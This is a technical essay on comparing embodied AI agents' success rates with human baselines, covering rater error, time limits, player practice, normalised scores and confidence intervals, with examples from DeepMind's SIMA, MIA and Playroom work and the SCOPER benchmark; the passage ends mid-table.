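Judges' instructions can be deliberately strict. In *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*, SIMA's expert judges, typically five per video, had to mark an attempt as a failure if the agent did something irrelevant first, even if it then completed the task.

Judges can give less credit for luck by rejecting attempts that begin with something other than the instructed task. An agent that ignores the instruction and tries one thing after another will sometimes do the right thing by accident. In a room with a carrot, a knife and a cutting board, for example, it may cut the carrot whatever the instruction was.

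People who understood the instruction can also fail under this rule. Experienced players succeeded only 60% of the time when the team gave them a set of tasks in No Man's Sky. One player who had to recharge a mining beam failed for opening the starship menu first. Another who had to mine oxygen failed for also switching the visor into analysis mode after scanning. Most people would probably be satisfied if a friend did these tasks for them in the same way. The team adds that even a perfect player might not reach 100%, because the judges disagreed about some ambiguous tasks.

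The same attempt can pass or fail depending on the scoring rules. Suppose a setter asks for a ball, and the solver picks up a duck, puts it down and then picks up the ball. Under the 2020 rules this would probably pass, because the team counted an episode as successful if the rater marked success at any point. In the Standardised Test Suite, raters marked the first success or failure they saw, so a rater who saw the duck as a failure would mark that and stop. SIMA's judges would fail the attempt. A live setter could pass or fail it, and might not mind the mistake if the solver picked up the ball soon afterwards.

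A 60% success rate under SIMA's rule therefore means something different from 60% in the Playroom. SIMA's rate is closer to the share of attempts in which the player did what the instruction asked without doing anything else first. Both definitions are valid, but researchers should not compare the raw rates.

Dividing by the human baseline helps only if the rule removes the same proportion of successes from people and agents. Suppose that under a lenient rule people succeed 90% of the time and an agent 60%, for a normalised score of 0.67. Under a strict rule, people drop to 72% because they like to look through menus, while the agent drops only to 54%. Its normalised score rises to 0.75, although neither people nor the agent behaved differently. If the agent took more unnecessary steps than people did, the strict rule would lower its score instead.

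Judges might also apply the same rule more harshly or more leniently to a machine than to a person. The SIMA Team guarded against this by using the same judges and procedure for people and agents, and by not telling the judges when they were watching a person. Judges may still guess from the way the character moves.

### How rating errors change the comparison

Even with identical rules and judges, errors in rating can change the normalised score. Two numbers describe the errors. Sensitivity is the share of true successes that raters accept, and specificity is the share of true failures that they reject. If the true success rate is $p$, the rate that researchers observe is

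$$q = \text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)$$

The first part counts the true successes that raters accept, and the second counts the failures that they accept by mistake.

Suppose that sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, that people truly succeed 95% of the time, and that an agent truly succeeds 60% of the time. The observed rates are

$$\text{people: } 0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.86$$

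$$\text{agent: } 0.9 \times 0.60 + 0.1 \times 0.40 = 0.58$$

Rating errors lower the observed success rate from 95% to 86% for people and from 60% to 58% for the agent. This raises the agent's normalised score, its success rate divided by that of people, from 63% to 67%. The agent looks closer to people than it is because it fails more often, which gives raters more failures to accept by mistake. The effect is larger for weaker agents. An agent that truly succeeds 20% of the time would appear to succeed 26% of the time, and its normalised score would rise from 21% to 30%.

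If researchers know the sensitivity and specificity, they can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

$$p = \frac{q + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

For the people in the example, this gives $(0.86 - 0.10)/0.80$, which is 95% again. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

DeepMind's balanced accuracy of about 90% cannot be used for both numbers in this formula. Raters accepted 93.27% of the human instruction-following episodes in 2020, which would give an impossible true success rate of 104%. With a sensitivity of 90%, raters would accept only 90% of episodes even from a perfect player. The raters in 2020 must therefore have accepted more than 90% of true successes, and if their balanced accuracy was about 90%, they must have been worse at recognizing failures than successes.

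Balanced accuracy is an average, so it doesn't show this difference. Each row below has a balanced accuracy of 90% and the same true rates as before, 95% for people and 60% for the agent.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed rate: people | Observed rate: agent | Observed normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 96% | 80% | 52% | 65% |
| 90% | 90% | 86% | 58% | 67% |
| 96% | 84% | 92% | 64% | 70% |

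The true normalised score is 63% in every row. The distortion grows as raters become more generous, even though their balanced accuracy stays the same.

Wrongly rejecting successes harms the comparison much less than wrongly accepting failures, because the error largely cancels out when researchers divide the agent's success rate by the human one. If raters never accepted a failure but rejected 10% of true successes, both rates would shrink by a tenth and the normalised score would stay at 63%. Wrongly accepted failures do not cancel out in this way. DeepMind's audit of 100 failures looked for wrongly rejected successes, which are the more serious error for the human success rate by itself.

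Both the correction and the cancelling assume that raters make mistakes at the same rate for people and agents, which may not be true. A person who fails may put the book on the edge of the right shelf, while a weak agent may just stand still. Raters will miss the first kind of failure more often, so their specificity could be lower for people.

Researchers can measure both numbers with reference episodes if the episodes include enough failures. If they chose 100 human episodes at random and about 7 were failures, their estimate of specificity would be based on those 7. They could add failures by agents, but they would need to choose near misses, because episodes in which an agent stands still reveal little about how raters judge difficult cases.

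## Measuring people in the agent's place

A human baseline can be misleading because of rating errors, but also because of the people researchers choose to do the agent's job and the conditions those people work under. If they have more practice or less time than the agent, their success rate changes, which makes the agent look better or worse by comparison.

A fair comparison requires the same tasks, interface, time limits, information, judging and number of attempts at each task for people and agents. It also requires comparable practice and judges who don't know whether they are watching a person or an agent. Using the same judges is easy, but giving a person and a program the same practice may be impossible, and even identical controls can be harder for one than for the other.

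### Experienced players in No Man's Sky

The SIMA Team's 2024 comparison in the space exploration game No Man's Sky matched many of these conditions. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* describes a separate set of tasks the team picked for it, ranging from "walk forward" to "use the analysis visor to identify new animals". People and agents saw the same game screen and acted through a keyboard and mouse, and the agents had no access to the game's internal data. The same judges rated both without being told which was which.

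| Player | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Experienced human players | 60% |
| SIMA | 34% |
| SIMA without language | 11% |

The version without language received no instructions in training or in the test. It succeeded only when its usual behaviour happened to match the instruction. Its 11% success rate shows how much of SIMA's 34% could have come from doing things that players often do anyway.

Practice was harder to match. The human players had helped collect the project's training data, so they already knew the game. They are a natural comparison for an agent that learns by imitation, because the result shows how much of their ability the agent picked up. But they are a poor guide to how the agent would compare with a new player.

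### View, controls and information

SIMA 2 outputs its key presses and mouse movements as text, which software carries out exactly, whereas a person has to find the right key and move the mouse by hand. *SIMA 2* lists trouble with fine control, inattention at the start and infrastructure delays among the main reasons people failed its tasks.

Delays can also affect people and agents differently. In the 2024 project, people played through a web browser while the game ran on Google's servers. The agent had learned in training to allow for late key presses. A person who normally plays at home, where the game responds almost at once, has to get used to the lag.

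One way to avoid these problems is to remove hand control from the test. In *SCOPER*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) test AI models on 870 household tasks in simulated homes, such as "clean the dishware that needs cleaning". A person or model chooses a skill, such as picking something up or opening it, and names the target. A fixed program then carries out the skill and returns images. The test has no live setter, and a program judges success from the final state of the home, but the human baseline serves the same purpose as in a live evaluation.

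Ten people did these tasks through the same interface as the models and succeeded in 95.4% of them. The best of ten models, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 42.1%. Since the program did all the physical work for both, the gap must come from choosing the wrong actions or stopping at the wrong time. The test therefore doesn't show whether a robot could pick up a plate.

In a second version of the test, the player had to point at the target in an image instead of naming it, and could no longer ask the program to look for a named object. People did just as well, at 95.6%, but GPT-6 Astra fell to 36.6%, even though players were allowed three times as many actions. So a change in the interface can widen the gap between people and an agent without making the task noticeably harder for people.

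A fair comparison depends as much on giving people and models the same information as on giving them the same controls. After each action, the SCOPER player receives only images and has to work out from them whether the action succeeded. When Wei and colleagues told the models whether each action had worked, the models' success rates rose by 6.8 to 12.4 percentage points. If only one side gets such messages, the comparison could be off by a similar amount.

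Researchers can control what the test provides, but not what people already know. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* gives the example that a driver watching for pedestrians cannot set aside everything else they know about how people look and behave. Someone cleaning a simulated kitchen likewise knows what a dirty plate looks like and where plates usually go. For an agent meant to work in homes, it seems right to let people use this knowledge, since the agent will need it too.

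### Time limits

Some tasks in the SIMA 2 tests allow only three seconds, in which a person has to read the instruction, find the right object and act. The SIMA Team therefore report human success both with the agents' time limits and without them.

People and agents face the same test when the limits apply to both. The human score without the limits shows roughly the best people could do, but it isn't a like-for-like comparison because the agent still has to finish in time. *SIMA 2* reports that the agent comes close to people on average in both cases.

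The limits affect some skills more than others. When the team removed them, human success in combat tasks rose substantially. To hunt a deer in Valheim, for example, a player usually has to crouch, approach from downwind and attack quickly. If the deer runs away, the player has to chase it, which takes time and some luck.

In games that were new to both, the team found that people were more likely to fail because they ran out of time, while agents failed because they explored badly. If so, the size of the gap between people and agents depends on the time limit. In an invented example, people and an agent might both succeed 30% of the time with 30 seconds per task. With two minutes, people might reach 70%, while the agent, which is looking in the wrong places, reaches only 40%. Testing only at 30 seconds would make the agent look as good as people.

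Researchers could set a long time limit, such as two minutes, note when each attempt succeeds, and calculate the success rate for several shorter limits from the same recordings. This would be slightly unfair to people, who may take their time if they know they have two minutes.

Even the same time limit can give an agent more time to think than a person if the simulation waits for the agent, as it did for the slow MIA\*\* in the Standardised Test Suite. A person playing in real time uses up the limit while thinking.

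SCOPER limits the number of actions instead of the time. A player gets 24, 36 or 48 actions, depending on the number of subtasks, and a few extra if the test deliberately makes an action fail. Slow and fast players get the same allowance, but speed doesn't affect the score, so a model that takes a minute over each choice scores the same as one that makes the same choices in a second each.

### Giving the steps together or one at a time

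Some SIMA 2 tests give the agent one instruction after another, and an attempt succeeds only if every step succeeds. Human participants instead received all the steps at the start, with instructions to complete them one at a time and in order.

Seeing the whole list may have helped people by letting them plan ahead. Someone who knows that the third step requires wood can look out for trees during the first. But the agent also had an advantage, because it could tell from the arrival of a new instruction that the last step had counted. A person with a list has to decide when a step is finished, and may move on too early.

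It is hard to guess which effect is larger, but even a small one matters in a long sequence. A player who completes each of five independent steps 90% of the time completes the whole sequence $0.9^5$, or 59%, of the time. At 85% per step, that falls to 44%. The mismatch also looks avoidable, since a program already decides when the agent is ready for its next instruction and could do the same for people.

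### Practice and repeated attempts

The SIMA Team also tested SIMA 2 in two games that they had left out of its training: ASKA, a survival game about building a Viking village, and Minecraft, using tasks from the MineDojo collection. To find out how hard these games are for a newcomer, the team recruited people who had played other video games but neither of these. The team gave the players written instructions on the controls and basic rules, but no help with particular tasks.

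After two or three tasks, these people knew how the game worked and how its world was laid out, so they were no longer novices. The team therefore measured people on their first attempts, which succeeded about 19% of the time on 16 MineDojo tasks and 32% on 25 ASKA tasks.

If researchers let novices continue, the baseline depends on how many tasks each person does. Suppose that people succeed 30% of the time on their first two tasks and 60% afterwards (again, invented figures). Someone who does four tasks averages 45%, while someone who does 20 averages

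$$\frac{2 \times 30\% + 18 \times 60\%}{20} = 57\%$$

Everyone started as a novice, but the second figure is close to the success rate of a practised player. An agent that begins every task afresh and does not learn during the test cannot improve with practice in this way.

Using only first attempts solves this, but it requires many people. An experienced person can attempt all 25 ASKA tasks, while a novice provides only one or two useful attempts, so researchers would need at least 125 novices to get ten attempts at each task.

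Even on the first attempt, a person and an agent may not be equally new to the game. SIMA 2 had never played Minecraft, but its underlying Gemini model could have learned from the large amount of material about the game. The SIMA Team included Minecraft partly to see how far Gemini's knowledge would help. ASKA probably allows a cleaner comparison, because it became available only in June 2024 and much less has been written about it.

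In another experiment in ASKA, described in *SIMA 2*, the agent had the most relevant practice. It repeatedly attempted a fixed set of tasks, a Gemini model scored the attempts from 0 to 100, and the team trained the agent on the scored attempts. At first the agent reached the pass mark of 50 on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds it passed all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played ASKA for at least several hours.

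This is good evidence that the agent can improve by itself, but weaker evidence that it plays better than experienced people. The agent had practised these exact tasks and was rewarded for behaviour that the scoring model rated highly, while the people had experience of the game but no such training. Independent judges and a new set of tasks would give a fairer comparison.

Giving an agent more attempts than a person can create another mismatch. If an agent has a 50% chance of success on each try, and researchers count a task as done when any of three tries works, its score rises to 87.5%. A person who has a 70% chance of success but gets only one try would then seem worse than the agent. DeepMind's Standardised Test Suite and SCOPER avoid this by running each agent several times and averaging the results.

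Averaging several attempts by the same person does not work as well, because people remember. A player who has spent a minute looking for a yellow candle will find it at once the next time. It is better to have several people attempt each task once.

Unlike agents, people also get tired and bored during a long test. Short sessions reduce this, and giving each person the tasks in a different order keeps the same tasks from always coming last.

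### Which people to compare with

Measured human performance can depend heavily on who is tested. On the Standardised Test Suite, the people DeepMind hired for such work, whom it called average annotators, succeeded in about 73% of attempts, while experts came close to 100% on the same situations. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* says that DeepMind's agents "appear to have reached average human annotator performance", but they still failed about a quarter of the situations that experts could handle.

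The paper shows no data for the experts, so their score is less certain than the average annotators' score. But the experts' score does suggest that nearly all the situations are solvable and that raters will accept a clean solution. If so, much of the average annotators' failure rate must come from the kinds of player and rater errors that DeepMind's audit found.

An average can also hide large differences between people. If half of them succeeded every time and the other half succeeded 46% of the time, the average would be 73%. An agent with a 73% success rate would be worse than the first half and better than the second. Reporting each person's success rate, or the share of people the agent outperforms, would show these differences.

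These are the main human baselines discussed so far.

| Test | People | Human success rate | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised Test Suite (2022) | Average annotators | about 73% | Raters |
| Standardised Test Suite (2022) | Experts | close to 100% | Raters |
| No Man's Sky (2024) | Experienced players | 60% | Expert players |
| MineDojo (2025) | First-time players | about 19% | Program |
| ASKA (2025) | First-time players | about 32% | Program |
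| SCOPER (2026) | Ten people who had not designed the tasks | 95.4% | Program |

The tests differ so much that the table does not rank these groups by skill, and "human level" means little unless the reader knows which people and which test it refers to.

The best comparison group depends on what researchers want to find out. If an agent is to replace a paid assistant, the natural comparison is someone who does that job and has the usual training. Average users make more sense if the agent would do tasks that people now do themselves. Experts are useful for finding out how well the tasks can be done, especially when a low score might otherwise mean that the tasks are faulty. Novices are the best comparison for an agent in an unfamiliar setting, as long as researchers take into account how quickly people learn.

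Researchers who assume that people would succeed, instead of measuring them, may overestimate how well they would do. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for judging machines against an exaggerated idea of human ability. It argues that researchers examine AI systems' performance sceptically but pay much less attention to how they choose and score the people. The experienced players' score in No Man's Sky was probably lower than anyone who assumed they could do every task would have expected.

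The opposite mistake is to compare the agent with a weak group and claim that it has matched people. The first-time players' 19% in MineDojo could easily be misused this way. *SIMA 2* says only that the agent's early performance is approaching that of a person new to the game, and warns against reading too much into direct comparisons.

Its reason is that people and agents often failed and succeeded in different ways. Suppose people and an agent each complete 8 of 25 tasks. If they complete the same eight, they may have similar abilities. But if people build shelters while the agent only opens menus, the equal scores are a coincidence, and a slightly different set of tasks would favour one or the other. Publishing results for each task would show which is the case.

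### Performance and competence

When a person fails a task because three seconds was too short, most people would say the person could have done it. Psychologists have long distinguished competence, which is what someone knows, from performance, which is what they manage to do on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should make the same distinction when comparing people with machines.

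In one of his examples, babies drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall. But when psychologists show them an object that seems to float in the air, the babies look at it longer than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they did not expect it to float. They seem to know that unsupported objects fall, and may drop their toys only because they can't control their hands very well.

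Removing an obstacle can also confirm that a difference is real. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English words, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Since he did not need to speak in order to sign, this made it more likely that he lacked the ability to learn grammar.

Firestone, writing mainly about image recognition, proposes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer. Researchers can put human-like limits on the machine, put machine-like limits on people, or adapt the task to each. In a game, they could slow the agent's mouse to human speed, give people the agent's short deadlines, or give people a few extra seconds to read the instruction.

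The third option conflicts with the rule that people and agents should get identical conditions. Whether to choose that option or follow the rule depends on the purpose of the comparison. If researchers want to know whether an agent understands instructions as well as people do, it makes sense to remove obstacles such as lag and awkward controls. If they want to know whether a person or an agent would do the job better, the obstacles belong in the test, because the user will have to deal with them in practice.

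When an agent has to act, it is also harder to say what counts as a mere obstacle to showing understanding. The SIMA Team gave their tasks to two ordinary Gemini models with no special training in playing games. The larger one succeeded only 7.0% of the time, even after considerable work on its prompts. It presumably knew what a campfire was and what "go to the campfire" meant, but could not steer a character there. Steering is a large part of what an instruction-following agent is for, so a test that excluded such failures as mere performance problems would leave out much of what it was meant to measure.

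The case for removing obstacles is stronger for people. An experienced player can press the right key, so a failure caused by lag is weak evidence of human ability, but it still lowers the human baseline and makes the agent look closer to people. This is a good reason to publish two human scores, as the SIMA Team did with their time limits.

### Using people to check the tasks

Human baselines also help find faults in the test. If capable people keep failing a task, the instruction may be unclear, or the program that scores it may be wrong.

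Before people attempted the SCOPER tasks, Wei and colleagues had a program attempt every one. Its success proved that each task was possible. But because the program could read the goal and the exact state of the home, its success did not prove that a player could work out what to do from the instruction and the images. For example, if a task required washing a bowl whose dirt was invisible on the screen, the program would still wash it.

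The ten human participants could find such faults because they had only the information that the models get and had not helped to design the tasks. Someone who designed a task with a running tap hidden in the bathroom could find the tap even if the instruction were unclear.

The participants did all 870 tasks in both versions of the test and failed 78 of the 1,740 episodes. The researchers traced none of these failures to an ambiguous instruction or success condition. This makes it much harder to blame the tasks for the models' low scores.

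This check can miss unclear instructions, because a person who correctly guesses what one means will succeed and the task will not appear among the failures. The researchers also settled on the final 870 tasks after reviewing the human results. If that review led them to remove or repair unclear tasks, finding none among the 78 failures is less surprising. Removing unclear tasks is sensible, but researchers should not remove a task merely because people found it hard. Doing so raises the human score and denies the agent the chance to succeed where people failed.

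The participants also had plenty of practice, averaging 174 episodes each on tasks drawn from only 35 basic types, some of them in combination. By the end, they would have known to look for dirty dishes and open cupboards. The 95.4% is therefore closer to a trained person's score than to a newcomer's. This affects the comparison with models that start each episode with no memory of the last, though it doesn't matter much for checking the tasks, since practised people are probably better at spotting faulty ones.

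### What to report about the people

Readers often cannot tell whether a human baseline was fair. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined the reports behind 101 benchmarks for AI models that work with images. A language model searched each report for details of the human baseline, and one of the researchers checked every entry. Only 49 benchmarks had a human baseline. Of these, one stated the participants' time limit, and one stated their screen resolution.

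Most such benchmarks consist of questions about pictures or documents, so the figures may not apply to live evaluations. An unreported time limit may have been fair, but readers who don't know it can't allow for its effect. A person who has ten seconds to look at a crowded picture may miss things they would find in a minute.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, lists requirements that would also suit live evaluations. Researchers should state how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. They should describe the conditions, including any resources people could use, and any differences between the human test and the AI test. If there is no human baseline, they should explain why one would be unsuitable or impractical. *SIMA 2* meets part of this standard by reporting that people saw all the steps of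 a sequence at once, so readers can consider how this difference from the agent's test affected the scores.

For live evaluations, it would also help to know how many tasks each person had already done and whether the researchers excluded any attempts. In DeepMind's audit of human failures in the Standardised Test Suite, the player did nothing in a quarter of the failed attempts. Excluding these would raise the human success rate from 73% to about 78%. This is reasonable, since someone who has stepped away tells us little about what people can do. But agents sometimes stand still too, and if researchers exclude only the idle human attempts, the two scores are calculated by different rules.

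## Agent success as a share of human success

Between 2020 and 2022, the success rate of DeepMind's agents in live sessions rose from about two thirds of the human rate to more than nine tenths of it. The figures behind this comparison are easy to misread, partly because some are success rates and others are ratios of two success rates.

### The live results from 2020 to 2022

In the Playroom, the best agent of 2020 succeeded in 59.01% of live episodes, give or take about one percentage point. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* reports similar results for instructions (60.10%) and questions (57.25%). Human solvers succeeded in more than 90% of episodes, so the agent's success rate was somewhat less than 66% of the human rate. On instructions alone, where raters accepted 93.27% of human episodes, the agent's share was 64%.

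MIA, the 2021 agent, succeeded over 70% of the time with live setters in the Playhouse. The abstract of *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* says that it interacts successfully with people "75% of the time", but this figure is the normalised score, which the paper later gives as MIA's share of the human rate. *Creating Interactive Agents with Imitation Learning*, a blog post about the same agent by Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2021), also gives it as a share.

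The arithmetic supports this reading. If MIA had succeeded 75% of the time, and this were also 75% of the human rate, people would never have failed. Dividing the success rate by the normalised score recovers the human rate:

$$\text{human rate} = \frac{0.70}{0.75} \approx 0.93$$

MIA's success rate was a little over 70%, so people succeeded about 93% of the time or more.

The 2022 agent learned by imitation first and then from people's marks of progress and error in recordings. If the setter had asked for a tissue roll to go on the bathtub, for example, picking up the roll earned a positive mark and dropping it on the floor a negative one. The team collected about 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes. They used them to train a reward model, a network that gives each moment of an episode a value $U$, which should rise after a positive mark and fall after a negative one. Comparing moments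 within one episode is easier than comparing two whole episodes, which may involve different houses and different requests. The agent then practised on replays of human setters, and its reward at each step was the change in value,

$$r_t = U(x_{t+1}) - U(x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is everything seen and said up to step $t$. Steps that brought it closer to the goal therefore earned a reward. During this practice it also kept learning to imitate people's recorded actions.

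In live sessions this agent succeeded 89% of the time, significantly more often than an agent trained only by imitation. It was also faster, especially at following instructions. The team timed tasks from the setter's request until the setter judged them complete.

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the agent's normalised score as 93% in some places and 92% in others, and DeepMind's blog post also gives 92%. Dividing the agent's 89% success rate by these scores gives a human success rate of 95.7% or 96.7%, so people succeeded about 96% of the time. Both scores may describe the same result, rounded differently. If the human rate was 96.2%, for instance, the normalised score would be about 92.5%, which could be reported as either figure.

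| Agent | Agent's success rate | Human success rate | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Playroom agent (2020) | 59% | above 90% | below 66% |
| MIA (2021) | over 70% | about 93% or more | 75% |
| Agent trained on human feedback (2022) | 89% | about 96% | 93% |

The difference between the first two rows is hard to interpret because the team changed the setting and the judges as well as the agent. Some separate evidence suggests that MIA was better. When trained on the old Playroom recordings, it beat an earlier behavioural cloning agent by 20% on average on scripted probe tasks, even though the earlier agent had also learned from extra information from the simulator. The change from 2021 to 2022 is easier to trust because the test stayed much the same and the team compared the new agent with one trained only by imitation.

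### Counting failures instead of successes

A normalised score of 93% makes the 2022 agent sound almost human. But it failed 11% of the time and people failed about 4% of the time, so it had nearly three times as many failures:

$$\frac{1 - A}{1 - H} = \frac{0.11}{0.04} = 2.75$$

Here $A$ is the agent's success rate and $H$ is the human success rate. By the same calculation, MIA and the 2020 agent each failed more than four times as often as humans.

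Someone who gives a household robot 100 requests would have to deal with 11 failures, compared with 4 from a person, and would probably notice the difference. The gap grows when a job needs several steps to all succeed. If a job takes four steps and each succeeds or fails independently, the agent completes $0.89^4$, or 63%, of such jobs, and people complete $0.96^4$, or 85%. The normalised score for the whole job is then 74%.

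The failure ratio also has a weakness, because it depends heavily on the exact human success rate. If people succeeded 95% of the time, the agent failed 2.2 times as often as they did, but if they succeeded 97% of the time, it failed 3.7 times as often. The normalised score would change only from 94% to 92%. The human rate is known only to about the nearest percentage point, so "nearly three times" is a rough figure.

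### Building towers

The same agent design did better than people on one kind of task, building towers. The team had human setters ask the imitation-trained agent to build towers in places and from objects the setters chose. They recorded 55,000 of these episodes, collected marks on them, and trained a new agent with the resulting reward model. Then they repeated the process with the new agent and another 66,000 episodes.

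DeepMind reports the success rates.

| Player | Success rate | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 28% | 46% |
| After one round of feedback | 57% | 93% |
| After two rounds | 72% | 118% |
| People | 61% | 100% |

These figures come from a Standardised Test Suite made for tower-building, so no live setter was present. The agent had also practised this one task an enormous amount. The result is good evidence that human feedback can help an agent outperform the people it first learned to imitate, but it doesn't show that the agent was better than people at following instructions in general. It still did worse than people in the live sessions, which covered many kinds of request.

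People's 61% is also low for a task that most adults could do with real blocks. Some of their failures may have come from awkward controls or strict raters, as in the team's audit of an earlier test suite. A low human rate makes it possible for an agent to score well above 100%, because the highest possible normalised score is $1/H$. That maximum is 164% for the towers but only 104% for the live sessions, where people succeeded about 96% of the time.

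After one round of feedback, the tower-building agent had a normalised score of 93%, the same as the 2022 agent's in live sessions. More recently, the technology news site SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that SIMA 2 completed 65% of its tasks in video games and other virtual worlds, compared with 71% for people and 31% for the first SIMA. SIMA 2's success rate was therefore about 92% of the human rate.

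| Result | Agent | People | Normalised score | Agent's failures for each human failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live sessions (2022) | 89% | 96% | 93% | 2.8 |
| Towers, one round (2022) | 57% | 61% | 93% | 1.1 |
| SIMA 2 (2025) | 65% | 71% | 92% | 1.2 |

The normalised scores are almost identical, but the underlying success rates are quite different. In the live sessions, the agent was reliable and people were much more reliable. In the other two tests, both failed often, at fairly similar rates. A reader who sees only "93% of human performance" cannot tell whether the agent was reliable or failed often, so the two success rates should always appear next to the ratio.

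### Subtracting successes that come by accident

An agent can sometimes succeed without understanding the instruction. In the No Man's Sky comparison in *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*, SIMA succeeded 34% of the time and experienced players 60%, but a version of SIMA that received no language succeeded 11% of the time. Dividing by the human success rate gives this version a normalised score of 18%, which seems high for an agent that cannot receive instructions.

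Researchers can correct for this by subtracting a floor $F$, the success rate of an agent that lacks the ability in question, from both rates:

$$\frac{A - F}{H - F} = \frac{34 - 11}{60 - 11} = 47\%$$

The plain ratio for SIMA is $34/60$, or 57%. With the floor, the version without language scores 0% and people still score 100%.

A simple model of luck leads to the same formula. Suppose a player understands and completes a share $k$ of the instructions, and succeeds by accident on a share $F$ of the rest. Then

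$$A = k + (1 - k)F \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{A - F}{1 - F}$$

SIMA's $k$ is 26%, and the human players' is 55%. Dividing the first by the second gives 47% again, because $1 - F$ cancels.

The model assumes that accidents are equally likely on every task, but an agent is much more likely to "walk forward" by accident than to identify a new animal with a visor. SIMA could probably have followed instructions as easy as "walk forward" anyway. If both SIMA and the players understood every task that an agent could complete by luck, luck added nothing to their scores, and the plain 57% would be the better measure of understanding. So it seems reasonable to treat 47% and 57% as the two ends of a range.

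The correction matters most when guessing is easy. Suppose an agent answers 70% of yes/no questions correctly and people answer 95% correctly. The plain ratio is 74%, but a coin toss would get half the answers right, and subtracting 50 percentage points from both scores lowers the ratio to 44%. The correction would hardly matter in the 2020 Playroom, where agents without vision or without language succeeded in less than 5% of episodes when raters judged recordings of them. Subtracting even 5 points from both scores would only lower the 66% above to 64%.

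Researchers used this kind of score for computer games well before they used it for instruction-following. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) describes how DeepMind's Deep Q-Network learned to play 49 Atari games from screen pixels. The usual "human-normalised score" for Atari is the formula above, with game points instead of success rates and an agent that presses buttons at random as the floor. Points have no fixed maximum, so an agent can score many times as much as a person in one game and nothing in another. Ratios of success rates are less extreme because success rates can't exceed 100%.

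The choice of floor depends on what the researchers want to measure. Random key presses would probably succeed less often than SIMA without language, which had learned what players usually do in these games. If the researchers subtracted the success rate of random key presses, SIMA's score would still include successes that came from those habits. Subtracting the rate of SIMA without language leaves only what the agent gains from using the instruction, which is closer to what a test of instruction-following is meant to measure.

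### The uncertainty of a ratio

Both success rates come from a limited number of attempts, so both contribute to the uncertainty of the normalised score. A common method works with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is approximately

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1 - A}{n_A A} + \frac{1 - H}{n_H H}}$$

where $n_A$ and $n_H$ are the numbers of attempts by the agent and by people. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio $R = A/H$ then runs from $R e^{-1.96s}$ to $R e^{1.96s}$.

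Take the 2022 success rates of 89% and 96%, with invented sample sizes of 1,000 attempts by the agent and 200 by people:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{0.11}{1000 \times 0.89} + \frac{0.04}{200 \times 0.96}} \approx 0.018$$

The agent's success rate is 93% of the human rate, with an interval from about 89% to 96%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the human rate, even though people failed less often, because there were so few human attempts. The interval would narrow to between 90% and 95% with either 9,000 more agent attempts (10,000 in total) or 800 more human attempts (1,000 in total). Researchers who test an agent thousands of times but measure people only briefly may therefore get more precision by spending more of their money on human attempts.

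The failure ratio is much less certain. With these invented sample sizes, people would have failed only 8 times. The agent would clearly have failed more often than people, but the interval around the ratio of 2.75 would run from 1.4 to 5.5.

These intervals treat every attempt as independent, but attempts in the same session share a setter and a house, so the correct intervals would probably be wider. The reported intervals also account only for random variation. If the judges are biased or people had worse controls, more attempts will narrow the intervals without correcting the error.

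### When the agent gets easier instructions

*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reports that setters give weaker agents easier instructions. An invented example shows how this could affect a normalised score.

| Player | Success on easy instructions | Success on hard instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 80% | 40% |
| People | 98% | 90% |

If half of everyone's instructions are easy, the agent succeeds 60% of the time and people 94%, for a normalised score of 64%. Now suppose that setters notice the agent struggling and make 70% of its instructions easy, while people still get half and half:

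$$\frac{0.7 \times 80\% + 0.3 \times 40\%}{0.5 \times 98\% + 0.5 \times 90\%} = \frac{68\%}{94\%} = 72\%$$

The agent has gained eight percentage points without following any instruction better than before.

Researchers can undo this by reweighting. They calculate the success rate separately for each level of difficulty $d$, choose one set of weights $w_d$ that add up to 1, and apply it to both sides:

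$$\text{reweighted score} = \frac{\sum_d w_d A_d}{\sum_d w_d H_d}$$

With equal weights for easy and hard instructions, this reproduces the 64%. The 2020 team did something similar when raters judged recordings. They ran about 200 episodes for each prompt, then weighted each prompt's success rate by how often the prompt appeared in the human recordings, so that agents and people were compared on the same mix of prompts.

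To reweight by difficulty, researchers need to know how hard each instruction was, which they can't judge from the prompt alone. Raters could grade each instruction's difficulty after seeing the room, without knowing who received it or whether the attempt succeeded. If they knew an agent had failed, they might assume the instruction was hard. Even accurate grades would leave some error, because the agent might still get the easier instructions within each grade.

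Researchers who reweight the results must also choose the weights. If both the agent and people got 70% easy instructions, the normalised score in the example would be 71%, and the comparison would be as fair as the one that gave 64%. The score would be 82% with only easy instructions and 44% with only hard ones. Dividing by the human rate does not remove the effect of difficulty, because hard instructions lower the agent's success rate proportionally more than the human rate. If researchers know what mix of instructions users will give, the weights should match it. Otherwise, they can publish the score for each level of difficulty and let readers apply their own weights.

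The mix of instructions and questions could not have changed the 2020 agent's overall live success rate much, because its rates for the two were less than three percentage points apart. A different selection of instructions or of questions could still have changed the result.

### Averaging over several games

When an agent plays several games, researchers can either average its normalised scores across the games or divide its average success rate by the average human success rate. The two methods can give very different results, as in this invented example.

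| Game | Agent | People | Normalised score |
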